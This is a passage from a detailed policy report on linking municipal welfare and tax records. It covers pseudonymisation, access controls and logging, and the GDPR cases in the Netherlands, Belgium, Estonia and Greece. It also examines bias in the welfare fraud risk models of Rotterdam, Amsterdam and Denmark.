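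Whether the firm can identify anyone depends on what other data it holds. If it also runs the energy company's billing system, it has names and addresses, and perhaps enough detail about each household to match many of the coded records. The city should ask what other data the firm holds before hiring it, and again if another company buys it. A promise not to identify people is useful, but it is weaker protection than the firm being unable to identify them. The court's test is whether identification is prohibited by law or practically impossible, and a contract clause may not count as a legal prohibition.

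Badly made codes can be traced back to the identity numbers they replace. Some offices create codes by running each number through a public formula called a hash function. A nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, so an ordinary computer can quickly hash them all and match the results to the codes. Random codes prevent this, as does a formula that uses a secret key the firm never sees. The city should also issue new codes for each project, so that the firm cannot combine two deliveries into a fuller profile.

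The firm probably doesn't need exact birth years or 200 areas to find patterns in subsidy take-up. The invented city can send the coarser file, with five-year age bands and 20 districts, and use a sample kept in its own offices to check whether the loss of detail changes the results much. It should record what it removed, how many people remained unique and what the firm could plausibly know. It should also set a date to repeat the test, because language models are reducing the time, cost and labour that identification requires, which the law takes into account.

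If the firm loses the file, people may still be at risk even though the records had no names. The city has to consider who may have found the records and what that person could link them to. It can reduce this risk by letting the firm's analysts work inside a secure environment that the city controls, so that no copy of the records leaves.

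## Controlling access, oversight and deletion

A contractor who works inside the city's own secure environment cannot remove the file, but the city's staff can still open it. The city has to decide whether the records should be combined at all, who may see them, who approves new links and when the data must be deleted. Few of the documented failures took any skill to cause. Municipal staff looked up celebrities, and a Greek agency was still running an obsolete server more than two years after consultants had warned it about its systems.

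### Three ways to join the records

A central store copies records from every source into one database. In a query system, the records stay in their original databases, and an official requests specific facts about one person. In a temporary join, a third party that both sides trust receives extracts, links them, hands over the result and destroys its files.

The amount of data a thief could take depends on the design. In the invented city, a thief who copies a central store gets the linked records of all 200,000 residents. In a query system, a thief with one caseworker's password gets whatever that caseworker can look up, which may be 300 clients or the whole city. A temporary join exposes all the linked records, but only for a few weeks, provided that the third party deletes its files.

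Queries work well for a decision about one person because they return current data. They work poorly for finding patterns, which requires many records at once. If offices save the answers in their own software, they can create a central store by accident.

### Belgium's directory of files

A 1990 law created Belgium's Crossroads Bank for Social Security, which connects roughly 3,000 bodies involved in social security. The bank keeps a directory of which bodies have a file on which person and uses it to route requests. It stores few of the records that pass through it.

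A body that wants data first applies to the Information Security Committee, which decides what data the body may receive and for what purpose, and publishes its decision. The Crossroads Bank then automatically checks each request and blocks it if the committee has not approved that kind of transfer, or if the requesting body has not registered a file on the person concerned. A pension office therefore cannot look up someone it has no dealings with unless it first registers a false file, which would leave a trace.

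Belgium already uses this network for something close to use A. The economy ministry regularly compares energy suppliers' customer lists with social security data, and households that qualify get a reduced tariff without applying.

Critics have focused on the committee. In 2021, the European Commission objected that some members of Belgium's data protection authority also sat on it, so they could end up supervising their own decisions. In 2022, the Constitutional Court annulled rules that let the committee decide who else could receive data from the COVID-19 contact-tracing database. The judges objected that parliament had no control over the committee's binding decisions.

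### Estonia's access logs

Estonia's X-Road, in use since 2001, sends requests directly from one body to another. Each body runs a server that encrypts, signs and timestamps its messages. The owner of a database decides which other bodies may query it and what they may ask. Both sides keep a log, so neither can later deny that a request took place.

Residents can see some of these lookups on a government website, the data tracker, and ask an unfamiliar office why it opened their record. But the tracker covers only databases whose owners have connected to it, and it helps only people who think to look. Because the exchange log proves only that one organisation asked another for a record, the requesting organisation has to check for itself whether its official had a good reason.

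In July 2021, an attacker exploited a flaw in a government photo service to download about 286,000 identity photos, using names and identity codes he had gathered elsewhere. Keeping databases separate did not prevent this, because a flaw in one service was enough to let him copy photos in bulk from the database behind it.

### New Zealand's research database

New Zealand's Integrated Data Infrastructure is a central store used only for research and statistics. The statistics office, Stats NZ, links records from areas including tax, benefits, health and education, and replaces names and identity numbers with codes. Researchers apply for access for a specific project. If approved, researchers can open only the datasets the project needs, in a secure environment, and staff check every table before it leaves that environment. The rules forbid using the store to make decisions about individuals.

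People in the database did not agree to be there and cannot opt out. Māori researchers have long objected that the government links data about their communities without giving those communities authority over its use. Good access controls do not resolve that objection, because the objection is about who decides how the data is used.

A secure store can also lead officials to want more data. In 2017, New Zealand's privacy commissioner examined the social development ministry's demand that charities hand over individual clients' records to receive funding. He found the demand excessive and warned that it could deter people from seeking help.

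### The Five Safes

Stats NZ assesses requests with the Five Safes, a framework that statisticians at Britain's Office for National Statistics devised in the early 2000s. It asks about five things:

- projects: is this use lawful and worthwhile?
- people: do the researchers have the training to follow the rules, and reason to do so?
- settings: does the place where they work prevent copying?
- data: how much could the records themselves reveal?
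- outputs: could the results identify anyone?

A strong control in one area can make up for a weak one elsewhere. The invented city's detailed file, in which about 88 percent of residents are unique, might be acceptable in a locked-down environment but not on a contractor's laptop.

This flexibility is also the framework's main weakness. Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and David Watts argued in 2020 that the framework gives officials no reason to prefer strong technical protection and does not require them to reassess the risk over time. An office can rate its people as safe because they signed a form, then relax its other safeguards.

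The framework also fits research much better than casework. Subsidy letters and fraud checks are meant to identify people, so the framework's question about outputs doesn't help with them. For uses A and B, the city needs rules about which officials may see which households' data.

### Matching without readable names

One team can link records by name, birth date and address without seeing anyone's income, while another analyses incomes with codes in place of names. The Welsh research databank SAIL separates identifiers from content in this way, and a health service body handles the names. SyRI also separated matching from analysis, which limited who saw names but did not make the project proportionate.

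Encrypted matching goes further by hiding names even from the people doing the matching. In the simplest version, each office runs its identifiers through the same formula with the same secret key. Identical names produce identical codes, but "Schmidt" and "Schmitt" produce completely different ones, so a single wrong letter causes a missed match.

In 2009, German researchers proposed a method that tolerates such errors. It splits each name into pairs of letters, with a blank at either end. "Schmidt" gives eight pairs (_S, Sc, ch, hm, mi, id, dt, t_), and "Schmitt" also gives eight, six of which are the same. A standard measure of their similarity is:

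2 × shared pairs / total pairs in both names = 2 × 6 / 16 = 0.75

The software uses the secret key to assign each pair several positions in a long row of zeros, and changes the zeros at those positions to ones. The resulting row is called a Bloom filter. Because the two names share most of their pairs, their rows mostly overlap, and a computer can estimate the 0.75 from the overlap without access to the letters.

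The feature that makes this method useful also leaks information. The most frequent pattern in the file probably belongs to the most common surname, and researchers have recovered names by comparing pattern frequencies with public lists. Adding random noise makes these attacks harder but causes more matching errors. Staff also cannot resolve doubtful matches by reading the records, so the city needs a separate sample with readable names to measure matching errors.

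### Who could look people up in Suwinet

Dutch municipalities and benefit agencies use a network called Suwinet to look up people's income, work and benefits. More than 20,000 staff have used it. In 2013, inspectors tested 80 municipalities against seven basic security norms. Only three municipalities met all seven, and 13 percent met none. In 16 percent of the municipalities, staff had looked up well-known Dutch people.

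Results were only a little better in the next round, when 13 of 78 municipalities met all seven norms. Inspectie SZW's *Suwinet ‘veilig omgaan met elkaars gegevens’* (2015) notes that the labour inspectorate had already reported poor security and occasional misuse several times. The government then threatened 198 municipalities with formal instructions, and by 2016 inspectors found that every municipality met all seven.

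Municipalities did not repeat that perfect score at the end of 2017, when the norms were stricter. Tweede Kamer's *Structuur van de uitvoering werk en inkomen (SUWI)* (2019), a letter from the state secretary to parliament, reports that 173 of 378 municipalities (46 percent) met all 11 norms then in force, and 63 fell short on four or more. The government had rewritten the norms and added four, partly to cover the checking of logs, and it now required an account from every municipality, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that security had worsened sharply within a year. Together, the two results suggest that many municipalities had fixed little beyond what the inspectors measured.

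One of the norms concerns role-based access, under which staff get the rights their job requires and managers review those rights regularly. A role can still be too broad if it lets every caseworker look up anyone in the country, including people their work doesn't involve. Suwinet's managers therefore also began limiting which people a municipality could look up. In Best, a town of 28,954 residents, nearly 1,100 people were receiving welfare services. Restricting the town's staff to those people gave them access to 0.006 percent of the Dutch population.

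The access control that prevents improper lookups was probably the most useful measure in the programme, because managers would otherwise have to find those lookups afterwards. It needs an exception for new applicants, and staff who use the exception should have to enter a case number.

The letter also reports that municipalities increasingly load Suwinet data directly into their own software. They then have to log lookups in that software themselves, because Suwinet records only the original transfer.

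### Finding misuse in the logs

Most municipalities now keep access logs, but few seem able to read them. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, visited three municipalities and questioned 29 municipal data protection officers for its report *Misbruik van persoonsgegevens door gemeenteambtenaren* (2026). About ten municipalities a year report that an employee looked at records unlawfully. Several learned of it only from criminal investigators or a resident's complaint, so the true number is probably higher.

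In the town of Brunssum, an employee passed residents' data to criminals. The mayor, Wilma van der Rijt, said staff had once thought it normal to ask a colleague to look up information they could not access themselves. Elsewhere, a municipality let a suspected employee leave under a settlement without going to the police, and another municipality hired the person for a similar job.

An official who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity has caused a data breach, which the municipality must record and often has to report. The authority considers this a breach even if the official had technical permission to open the record or did not share the information, though some municipalities had believed otherwise.

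The authority recommends checking for lookups outside office hours, sudden increases in lookups, searches for colleagues, relatives or well-known people, and repeated searches for the same person. Targeted checks matter because improper lookups are rare. Suppose the invented city has 100 caseworkers who each open 40 records a day, 200 days a year, and that 400 of the resulting 800,000 lookups are improper. A random check of 2,000 lookups would find about one improper lookup. If the city instead listed every lookup of a person without an open case, the list might contain 8,000 lookups, 300 of them improper. A random check of 2,000 from that list would find about 75 improper lookups.

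The other 100 improper lookups in this example concern people who do have an open case, such as an official's former partner who receives a benefit. The city will rarely detect these lookups from a log alone. Letting residents see who opened their file, as Estonia partly does, gives the city another way to find them.

### Citizen numbers in published documents

Access rules do little to protect personal data if a municipality then publishes it on its website. *Dutch councils still publishing residents’ personal data* (Quell, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Dutch broadcaster NOS and its programme Nieuwsuur found residents' citizen service numbers in 255 documents that municipalities had published. Most dated from 2016 and 2017, but 99 appeared after stricter rules took effect in 2018. One document, from Pijnacker-Nootdorp, contained the numbers of 43 people who had commented on a building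 plan.

In October 2017, the data protection authority had already warned municipalities by letter that publishing such details was often unlawful, and VNG, their association, had urged its members to study the letter. Many municipalities now use software to black out personal data, and in most cases an employee checks the result, but attachments are easy to miss. The Municipality of Voorschoten's *Municipality Takes Immediate Action Following NOS Investigation into Personal Data* concerns an appendix to a charity's articles of association that contained three directors' passport numbers.

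NL Times' *Dutch municipalities still leaking citizen data 9 years after order to tighten* (2026) quotes VNG's defence that municipalities have to anonymise millions of documents without a separate budget. The complaint is fair, and the 255 documents the journalists found are few by comparison. But 255 is a minimum, because the journalists searched only for data that should obviously never appear. The authority had received more than 120 reports of accidental publication by mid-July 2026, compared with 75 in all of 2025, though greater awareness may explain part of the rise.

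Although none of these documents came from a linked dataset, the leak matters for linking because anyone who holds two files containing citizen service numbers can match their records exactly. A city should therefore not use that number as the code in its own linked dataset. It can also use software to scan every outgoing document for strings of digits in the number's format, which are much easier to detect than names.

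### The Greek ransomware case

Greece's family ministry pays for nursery places through vouchers. EETAA, a company that supports local government, runs the programme as the ministry's data processor. In March 2025, attackers encrypted its databases and claimed in a note to have copied them. The databases covered ten years, about 700,000 applications and 2.5 million people, and included incomes, tax numbers, disabilities and children's arrival and departure times.

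The Hellenic Data Protection Authority's *ΑΠΟΦΑΣΗ 15/2026* (28 July 2026) reports that the attackers got in through a well-known weakness in an obsolete server, which supported outdated software for a different programme, a database of abused women. Consultants had warned EETAA about the state of its systems in late 2022. In October 2024 EETAA signed an agreement to modernise them, but it had not carried this out when the attack came.

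EETAA argued that it could not halt programmes that served the public and that it depended on the state for money. The authority rejected both arguments. It found that keeping vulnerable systems full of sensitive data in use harms the public interest, and that the file contained no evidence that anyone had considered a repair and rejected it as too expensive. It accepted that a successful attack does not by itself prove security was inadequate. But this weakness was known and easy to exploit, so leaving it open was at least gross negligence.

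The ministry said its own systems were intact and that EETAA was responsible. The authority disagreed, because a controller must check that its processor offers sufficient guarantees, and the ministry had made no real assessment. EETAA said it had told the ministry about the problem, but the ministry denied this, and EETAA produced no document to prove it.

The last data processing contract covered 2022–23. The ministry argued that it still applied because the programme continued unchanged each year. The authority called a contract an essential guarantee and found that the lack of one had contributed materially to the incident.

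| Fault | Ministry (controller) | EETAA (processor) |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate security | €150,000 | €100,000 |
| No valid contract | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Total | €200,000 | €150,000 |

MLex's *Greek ministry, EETAA fined €350,000 after ransomware attack* (2026) reported the fines on 1 September. They amount to 14 cents per person affected. The orders may have more effect than the fines. They required the two bodies to sign a contract within one month, and EETAA to complete its planned security measures in the same month.

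The authority did not fine anyone for keeping ten years of records. EETAA may have needed some of them for audits of the EU funds that supported the programme, but auditors rarely need details such as the date a child left nursery in 2015. If EETAA had kept only two years of applications online, the attack would probably have exposed about a fifth as many.

### Controllers and supplier contracts

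Under Article 26 of the GDPR, two public bodies are joint controllers if they jointly decide why and how to link records. They must agree who informs people, who answers requests and who handles a breach. A resident can still turn to either of them. In the invented city, the tax authority would probably become a joint controller for use A if it helped design the selection rules, but not if it only gave the yes-or-no answers that a law required.

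Article 28 requires a contract between the city and any firm that processes data for it. The contract must state the subject, duration and purpose of the processing and the types of data. It must require the firm to act only on documented instructions, secure the data, allow the city to inspect, and delete or return all the data at the end. It must also cover subcontractors. The city should set a calendar reminder for the end date, since the Greek contract failed because it expired.

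The city's contract with the firm should go beyond the legal minimum. It should bar the firm from using the data to improve its own products, and give the city the right to show the code to auditors and courts. Telangana kept the code of its matching system secret, citing its supplier's rights.

Dutch municipalities depend heavily on such firms, as Liesbet van Zoonen found in *Data governance and citizen participation in the digital welfare state* (2020). Perhaps only Amsterdam had the money and expertise to build its own data warehouse, which combines data from many departments. Rotterdam withdrew from a €5 million plan to have a consultancy build one. Enschede expected to put its welfare data in order in half a year, but needed three and a half years. A city needs to understand its supplier's work to give meaningful instructions, so it should employ at least one person who understands that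 work.

### Who approves a new link

A project team is unlikely to judge its own request for data impartially. The invented city could set up an access committee that includes people from outside the administration, such as a statistician, a lawyer and someone who receives benefits. The committee would examine each request and could refuse it or approve fewer fields. The data protection officer should advise but not vote, because the GDPR bars officers from tasks that create a conflict of interest.

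The committee should publish its decisions with reasons. If it has approved every request in full for two years, the requests may be unusually good, or the committee may not be examining them closely.

The elected council should decide whether to create a link, and the committee should handle the requests made under it. Belgium's difficulties came partly from leaving too much to a committee. Council approval cannot replace a missing national law, but it forces a public debate and lets residents know who is responsible. The council needs a short description of the link, the cheaper alternatives, the expected errors and an end date. The link lapses after that date unless councillors renew it.

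A public register should then list each link with its purpose, sources, legal basis, supplier and latest audit, so that outsiders can check the city's work. The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in 2022, and *AVG Onderzoek* (Bagchi, 2025) used it to examine GDPR compliance in the ten largest municipalities. A register that depends on offices to enter their own systems will miss some, so auditors should compare it with the city's invoices and network connections.

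Each municipal executive gives its council a yearly statement on Suwinet security. As a last resort, the ministry can disconnect a municipality that does not improve. This sanction is hard to use because it would most affect residents waiting for a benefit decision.

### Did Dutch data projects have a democratic mandate?

Van Zoonen argues that Dutch municipalities developed data warehouses, dashboards and predictive models in an "institutional void", without a clear democratic mandate. In 2015, municipalities took over much of social policy from the national government and had to control its cost. They turned to data largely out of public view. Before the 2018 local elections, an umbrella group for welfare advisory councils listed 15 policy issues for its members to raise, none of which concerned data, algorithms or privacy.

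In her most telling example, a member of Rotterdam's client council, which represents benefit recipients, asked to use municipal data to study what happened to older unemployed people. The city refused because it was unsure whether the GDPR allowed this, so privacy law kept out the people whom the data described, even though her own research team had access.

The argument is too broad in one respect, because Parliament had authorised some of the links, including SyRI, and councils had received statements on Suwinet security since the 2017 reporting year. But SyRI's law passed without debate, and the security statements covered whether staff handled the data safely, not whether the city should have it. There was still a "void" when someone decided to start a local project.

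Since then, a court has stopped SyRI, and the algorithm register has made some local systems visible. Parliament debated and amended the partnerships act, and the lower house has voted on whether agencies may reuse outreach data for enforcement. Amsterdam consulted its council of benefit recipients and their advocates about a planned fraud model. The council opposed the model but could not veto it, and the city tested it anyway.

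These changes have narrowed the gap more in national politics than in municipalities, where the data protection authority still saw lapses in 2024. No one seems to have counted how many councils voted on a particular link before it began, so van Zoonen's claim about local projects can't yet be confirmed or shown to be out of date.

### Deleting the data and proving it

A usable deletion rule specifies an event, such as the posting of the letters or the end of the appeal period, and a maximum number of days after it, because "We delete data when we no longer need it" sets no deadline.

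The city must then find every copy, which may include backups, spreadsheets, test systems, email attachments and files sent to other offices. One practical method is to encrypt each project's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the project ends, which also makes the backups unreadable. This doesn't protect copies that someone exported in readable form, which is another reason to keep the data inside a controlled environment.

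A supplier's certificate of deletion is only a statement by the supplier. The city has better proof if it has a list of every location that held the data, the date and method of deletion, and the result of a search test. In the test, someone other than the supplier looks for a few known records, including in a restored backup. The city can keep this proof without keeping the personal data.

Some offices prefer to anonymise old records instead, but in the guide by Ferro and colleagues, anonymisation has to be full and irreversible.

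The city should keep some records after it deletes the data, including the list of false matches that staff have corrected. It also needs to keep access logs and incident records long enough to investigate complaints. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suspected 12 unreported breaches in a list of integrity cases from 2020 to 2022, but the municipalities no longer had enough information to establish what had happened. Access logs reveal who had dealings with the welfare office, so the city should restrict access to them and set a date for deleting them too.

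### Access for the two uses

The hypothetical city does not need a permanent central database for either use. For use A, if the tax authority will not post the letters itself, the city can ask it a yes-or-no question once a year. For use B, the city can request a comparison of declared and recorded income for current recipients only.

| Role | Use A: subsidy letters | Use B: income checks |
|---|---|---|
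| Matching staff | Names, birth dates and addresses; no incomes | The same, for current recipients only |
| Caseworkers | Names and addresses of households due a letter | Discrepancies for their own clients |
| Fraud investigators | Nothing | Cases that a caseworker has verified and referred |
| Analysts | Coded records with age bands and 20 districts, in the secure environment | Coded results of completed checks |
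| Supplier | Synthetic data for testing; real data only under supervision | The same |
| Log reviewers | Who opened which record, when and for which case | The same |
| Council and public | Totals, error rates and costs | The same |
| Deletion | Tax answers within 30 days of posting the letters | Matching incomes within 30 days; discrepancies after the case and any appeal end |

Caseworkers see discrepancies before investigators do because many discrepancies have an innocent explanation, such as a job that ended last year. Investigators have no access under use A, as the blank cell in the table shows. This is the restriction most likely to face pressure to be relaxed, so the software should enforce it. If a manager later grants the fraud unit access, the change should be logged and reported to the access committee the same day.

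## Building and testing the risk model

Even if analysts see only coded records, inspectors who rely on their model can visit the wrong homes. The model is trained on past cases to find which combinations of facts went with an outcome such as an incorrect claim, and it then gives every current recipient a risk score. Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Denmark's national benefits agency have all built such models. Journalists and campaigners obtained enough material on all three to show how the errors arise.

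### From linked records to an inspection

The first step is to choose what the model should predict. Fraud is a difficult outcome to use because it requires proof of intent, which files rarely contain. Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam's "yes fraud" label also covered unintentional breaches, so the city's model may partly have learned who has trouble with forms. Amsterdam predicted whether an application was "investigation worthy", and admitted that this was open to subjective interpretation. An overpayment above a set amount that stands after any appeal would be a clearer outcome, though it would leave fewer cases to learn from.

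Rotterdam justified using a label that covered both mistakes and fraud by saying that a mistake becomes more unpleasant for the resident the longer it goes unnoticed. Recipients must report changes in their finances or living situation, so there is good reason to find mistakes early. But a phone call would resolve many of them, and staff cannot tell from a score that combines mistakes with fraud whether to phone or investigate.

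The analyst then collects past cases with a known outcome (the label) and attaches the input variables, the facts the linked dataset held about each person when the case began. The analyst must leave out later updates. If the file shows that a payment stopped after the investigation, for example, the model will look accurate in testing but fail in use, when that information is not yet available.

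During training, the software searches for rules that reproduce the labels. The city then sets a threshold score above which staff act, and decides what they do. The same score could lead to a letter asking for a payslip or to an unannounced visit.

### Why past investigations are a biased sample

A city knows the outcome only for people it has investigated, and it rarely chose all of them at random. Suppose 5 percent of both men and women in the invented city claim incorrectly. Its inspectors have checked 800 men in routine sweeps and found 40 incorrect claims, or 5 percent. They have also checked 200 women after tip-offs and found 50, or 25 percent, because tip-offs are often well founded. A model trained on these 1,000 cases will rate women as five times as likely as men to claim incorrectly, although the true rates are equal.

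Rotterdam's training data were unrepresentative. They combined random checks with anonymous tips, studies of particular groups and people the model had selected. About half the people in the data had a recorded breach, compared with 21 percent of those checked at random. The data included 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880, yet age influenced the score far more than any other variable.

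The bias can also reinforce itself, as SyRI's critics warned about its problem districts. Breaches found in groups the model targets enter the next year's training data, while breaches in groups that nobody checks go undetected. Adding more cases does not help if staff choose them the same way, so a city needs to keep checking some people at random.

### Rotterdam's model

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. The model's 315 inputs included caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) also lists the length of someone's last romantic relationship, how often they had emailed the city and whether they played sports.

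Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees. It had 500 trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it. A tree assigned each person a value based on the answers to up to nine questions, such as whether they were a woman, and each answer determined the next question. The software added up the 500 values and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1. Because the questions depended on earlier answers, the same fact could affect two people's scores quite differently, and an official could hardly have explained a high score to the person who received it.

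Each year, the city investigated the people with the highest scores, 1,000 on average. Some had to send bank statements. Others received home visits in which inspectors reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to cuts, large repayment demands or the end of a benefit.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50 percent better than random selection. If random checks find a breach in 21 percent of cases, such a model would find one in about 32 percent. That is about 105 more breaches per 1,000 checks, but some 685 of every 1,000 people investigated would still have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing", which is too harsh if taken literally. Still, the gain is small for a system that processed 315 facts about each of 30,000 people.

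Rotterdam's code contained a script to test whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that nobody had used it. Similar internal tests later found bias, and the city changed the variables four times before it put the model on hold in 2021.

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have spotted the problem before launch by studying the list of inputs alongside the history of Dutch welfare policy. Several inputs concerned motherhood, household composition, past partners and language courses, so it was foreseeable that migrant mothers would attract attention. A list of inputs does tell a city which groups to worry about. It cannot show how large the effect is, or even its direction, so the city still has to test the model.

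### Changing one attribute at a time

Lighthouse Reports had the trained model and, through the city's mistake, the training data. It ran two comparisons. In the first, it scored the real records and compared the results across groups, such as women and men. In the second, it made two copies of all the records, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and left everything else unchanged. Any difference between a person's two scores therefore came from gender alone. The journalists counted the highest-scoring 10 percent as high risk, the same threshold as in Rotterdam's code.

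Some attributes depend on others. Someone who is not a parent, for example, must have zero children. The journalists found more than 130 such dependencies and changed the affected variables together.

Parenthood shows why both comparisons were necessary. Parents appeared in the high-risk group almost 1.7 times as often as their share of the data suggested. When the journalists changed the data so that everyone had one child, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the effect therefore came from facts that tend to accompany parenthood, such as a past relationship, so deleting the parenthood variables would have changed little.

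For gender, the pattern was reversed. Women's actual scores were on average 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only gender produced a gap of almost 0.02. Other differences between women and men, perhaps women's better Dutch, offset part of the penalty for being a woman. Overall, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged.

Language had a larger effect. The model flagged 2.2 times as many people when everyone's Dutch was set to poor as when it was set to good. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination based on origin. Rotterdam later accepted that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, though it pointed out that some Dutch-born residents also have low literacy. The city could not explain why many recipients had the language code "0", which was over-represented in the high-risk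 group.

The effects also accumulated. When the journalists gave everyone the attributes of a migrant mother with money problems, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they gave everyone those of a single Dutch man.

The journalists acknowledged limits to their tests. Most importantly, they did not have the labels, so they could show that the model flagged women more often, but not whether women had more incorrect claims or whether the model was wrong about them more often. Some of the altered records described very rare kinds of people, such as someone over 60 with a young child. The journalists also tested only the version used in 2020 and 2021. Rotterdam retrained the model every year, although 70 percent of the variables had stayed the same since the first version.

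### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. It screened new applications, whereas Rotterdam's model ranked people already on benefits. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

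The model used 15 inputs, such as a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided proxies such as postcodes. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists only two sources, the population register and the application itself, so the model needed far less data linking than Rotterdam's. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up, so staff can see what raised a score. If the model flagged an application, one employee checked the flag, another investigated and a third made the decision.

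The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations and then had to decide how to define fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version of the model under four definitions of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
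| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

By the first three measures the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, and by the fourth it treated Dutch applicants worse. The reason is that the two groups had different rates of applications labelled as worth investigating. The figures imply about 47 percent for Dutch applicants and 60 percent for the others. For any group, the measures are connected by this equation:

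false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × w/(1 − w) × t

Here the false positive rate is the third measure in the table, p is the share of people in the group who are worth investigating, w is the share of flags that are wrong, and t is the share of cases worth investigating that the model finds. Suppose a model finds half of the incorrect claims in two groups of 1,000 people, and half of its flags are wrong in both. In the first group, 100 people have incorrect claims, so the model wrongly flags 50 of the other 900, or 5.6 percent. In the second group, 200 people have incorrect claims, so it wrongly flags 100 of the other 800, or 12.5 percent. A person with a correct claim is more than twice as likely to face an investigation in the second group as in the first. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps between the groups at once, but as long as p differs between them, no model that makes mistakes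 can close all of the gaps.

Amsterdam chose the second measure in the table to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It tested the first version of the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14 percent more often than women.

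The city then tested its caseworkers for bias in the same way. They were biased too, but in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data. Among applications worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. They did the reverse for the other applications. This removed most of the nationality gap in wrongful flags, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the disadvantage for full-time parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that equal treatment of migrants overall could conceal unequal treatment of migrant women.

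### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that the city carried out more investigations than before, but that the share that proved justified hardly improved.

The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable than the journalists'. According to the city, the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists used group-by-group results that the city calculated for them, although the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures. During the pilot, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so nobody could compare the bias of the two on the same applications,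 and the city's claim of better performance is weakly supported.

The threshold probably contributed to the extra investigations. Smart Check flagged every application that scored above 0.56. More than half of its training cases were labelled as worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the real population. In evenly split data, a well-calibrated score of 0.56 means a 56 percent chance that an application deserves investigation. If only 7 percent of applications deserve it, the same evidence implies a chance of about 9 percent. The city could have raised the threshold, but this would not have explained why the bias had changed direction.

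Chance may explain some of that change, and the pilot was too small to tell. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 of the 800 women and 80 of the 800 men. Women would then be wrongly flagged about 22 percent more often, but a model that treated both groups equally would still produce a gap at least this large about 15 percent of the time.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from Deloitte. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that the city had returned to caseworkers who were also biased. His objection has merit, and Amsterdam has repeatedly postponed its promised report on human bias. Stopping was still reasonable because the city had no clear benefit to weigh against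 the risk. It could have kept measuring bias among caseworkers without the model.

### Denmark's merged registers

The Joint Data Unit of Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, links registers of residents, buildings, businesses, income, tax and vehicles nationwide. It produces a list of cases that merit questions, which officials call a "wonder list". As of 2019, the agency used up to 60 algorithms for fraud detection and other purposes, according to Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024). Amnesty International obtained partly redacted documents on four of them.

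One risk model is designed to detect fictitious jobs behind claims for maternity pay. It was trained on only about 30 known cases of fraud. If a trait appears in 3 of 30 cases, the estimate is 10 percent, but the true share could easily lie between 2 and 27 percent. Its inputs include a salary increase before the leave and an employer owned by a relative. Both are reasonable to check, but they are also common in honest family firms.

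"Really Single" looks for people who claim benefits as single parents or pensioners but may live with a partner. It uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the records at random and treats a record as unusual if it ends up alone after few splits. This method does not need data from past investigations, so it avoids their bias, but using it to flag possible fraud means treating unusual households as suspicious. Such households include couples who live apart because of a disability and migrant families with several generations under one roof, according to Amnesty's researcher Hellen Mukiri-Smith, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Denmark's AI-powered welfare system fuels mass surveillance*.

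"Model Abroad" estimates how strongly a person is tied to other countries, partly from citizenship, to find people who have moved away without reporting it. Amnesty International considers this direct discrimination against people from outside the European Economic Area, and asked the agency for a joint audit and for results by demographic group. The agency refused the audit, citing sensitive data and the risk that people would learn to evade the checks. It also said that it held no demographic data and that it overwrote its high-risk lists. Amnesty therefore has no error rates, so its evidence shows a risk of discrimination but not how much occurs.

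The agency's board replied in a statement to the employment minister (Udbetaling Danmark, 2024) that the unit uses nine registers from five authorities and its own systems, but no data from social media, phone companies or private data brokers. It said that it uses no sensitive data such as ethnicity or religion, and that citizenship does not legally count as sensitive. It also denied Amnesty's charge of social scoring, which the EU's AI Act bans. A caseworker examines every case before any payment stops. Denmark's parliamentary ombudsman, Folketingets Ombudsmand, likewise says the models prioritise cases but do not decide who is entitled to a benefit.

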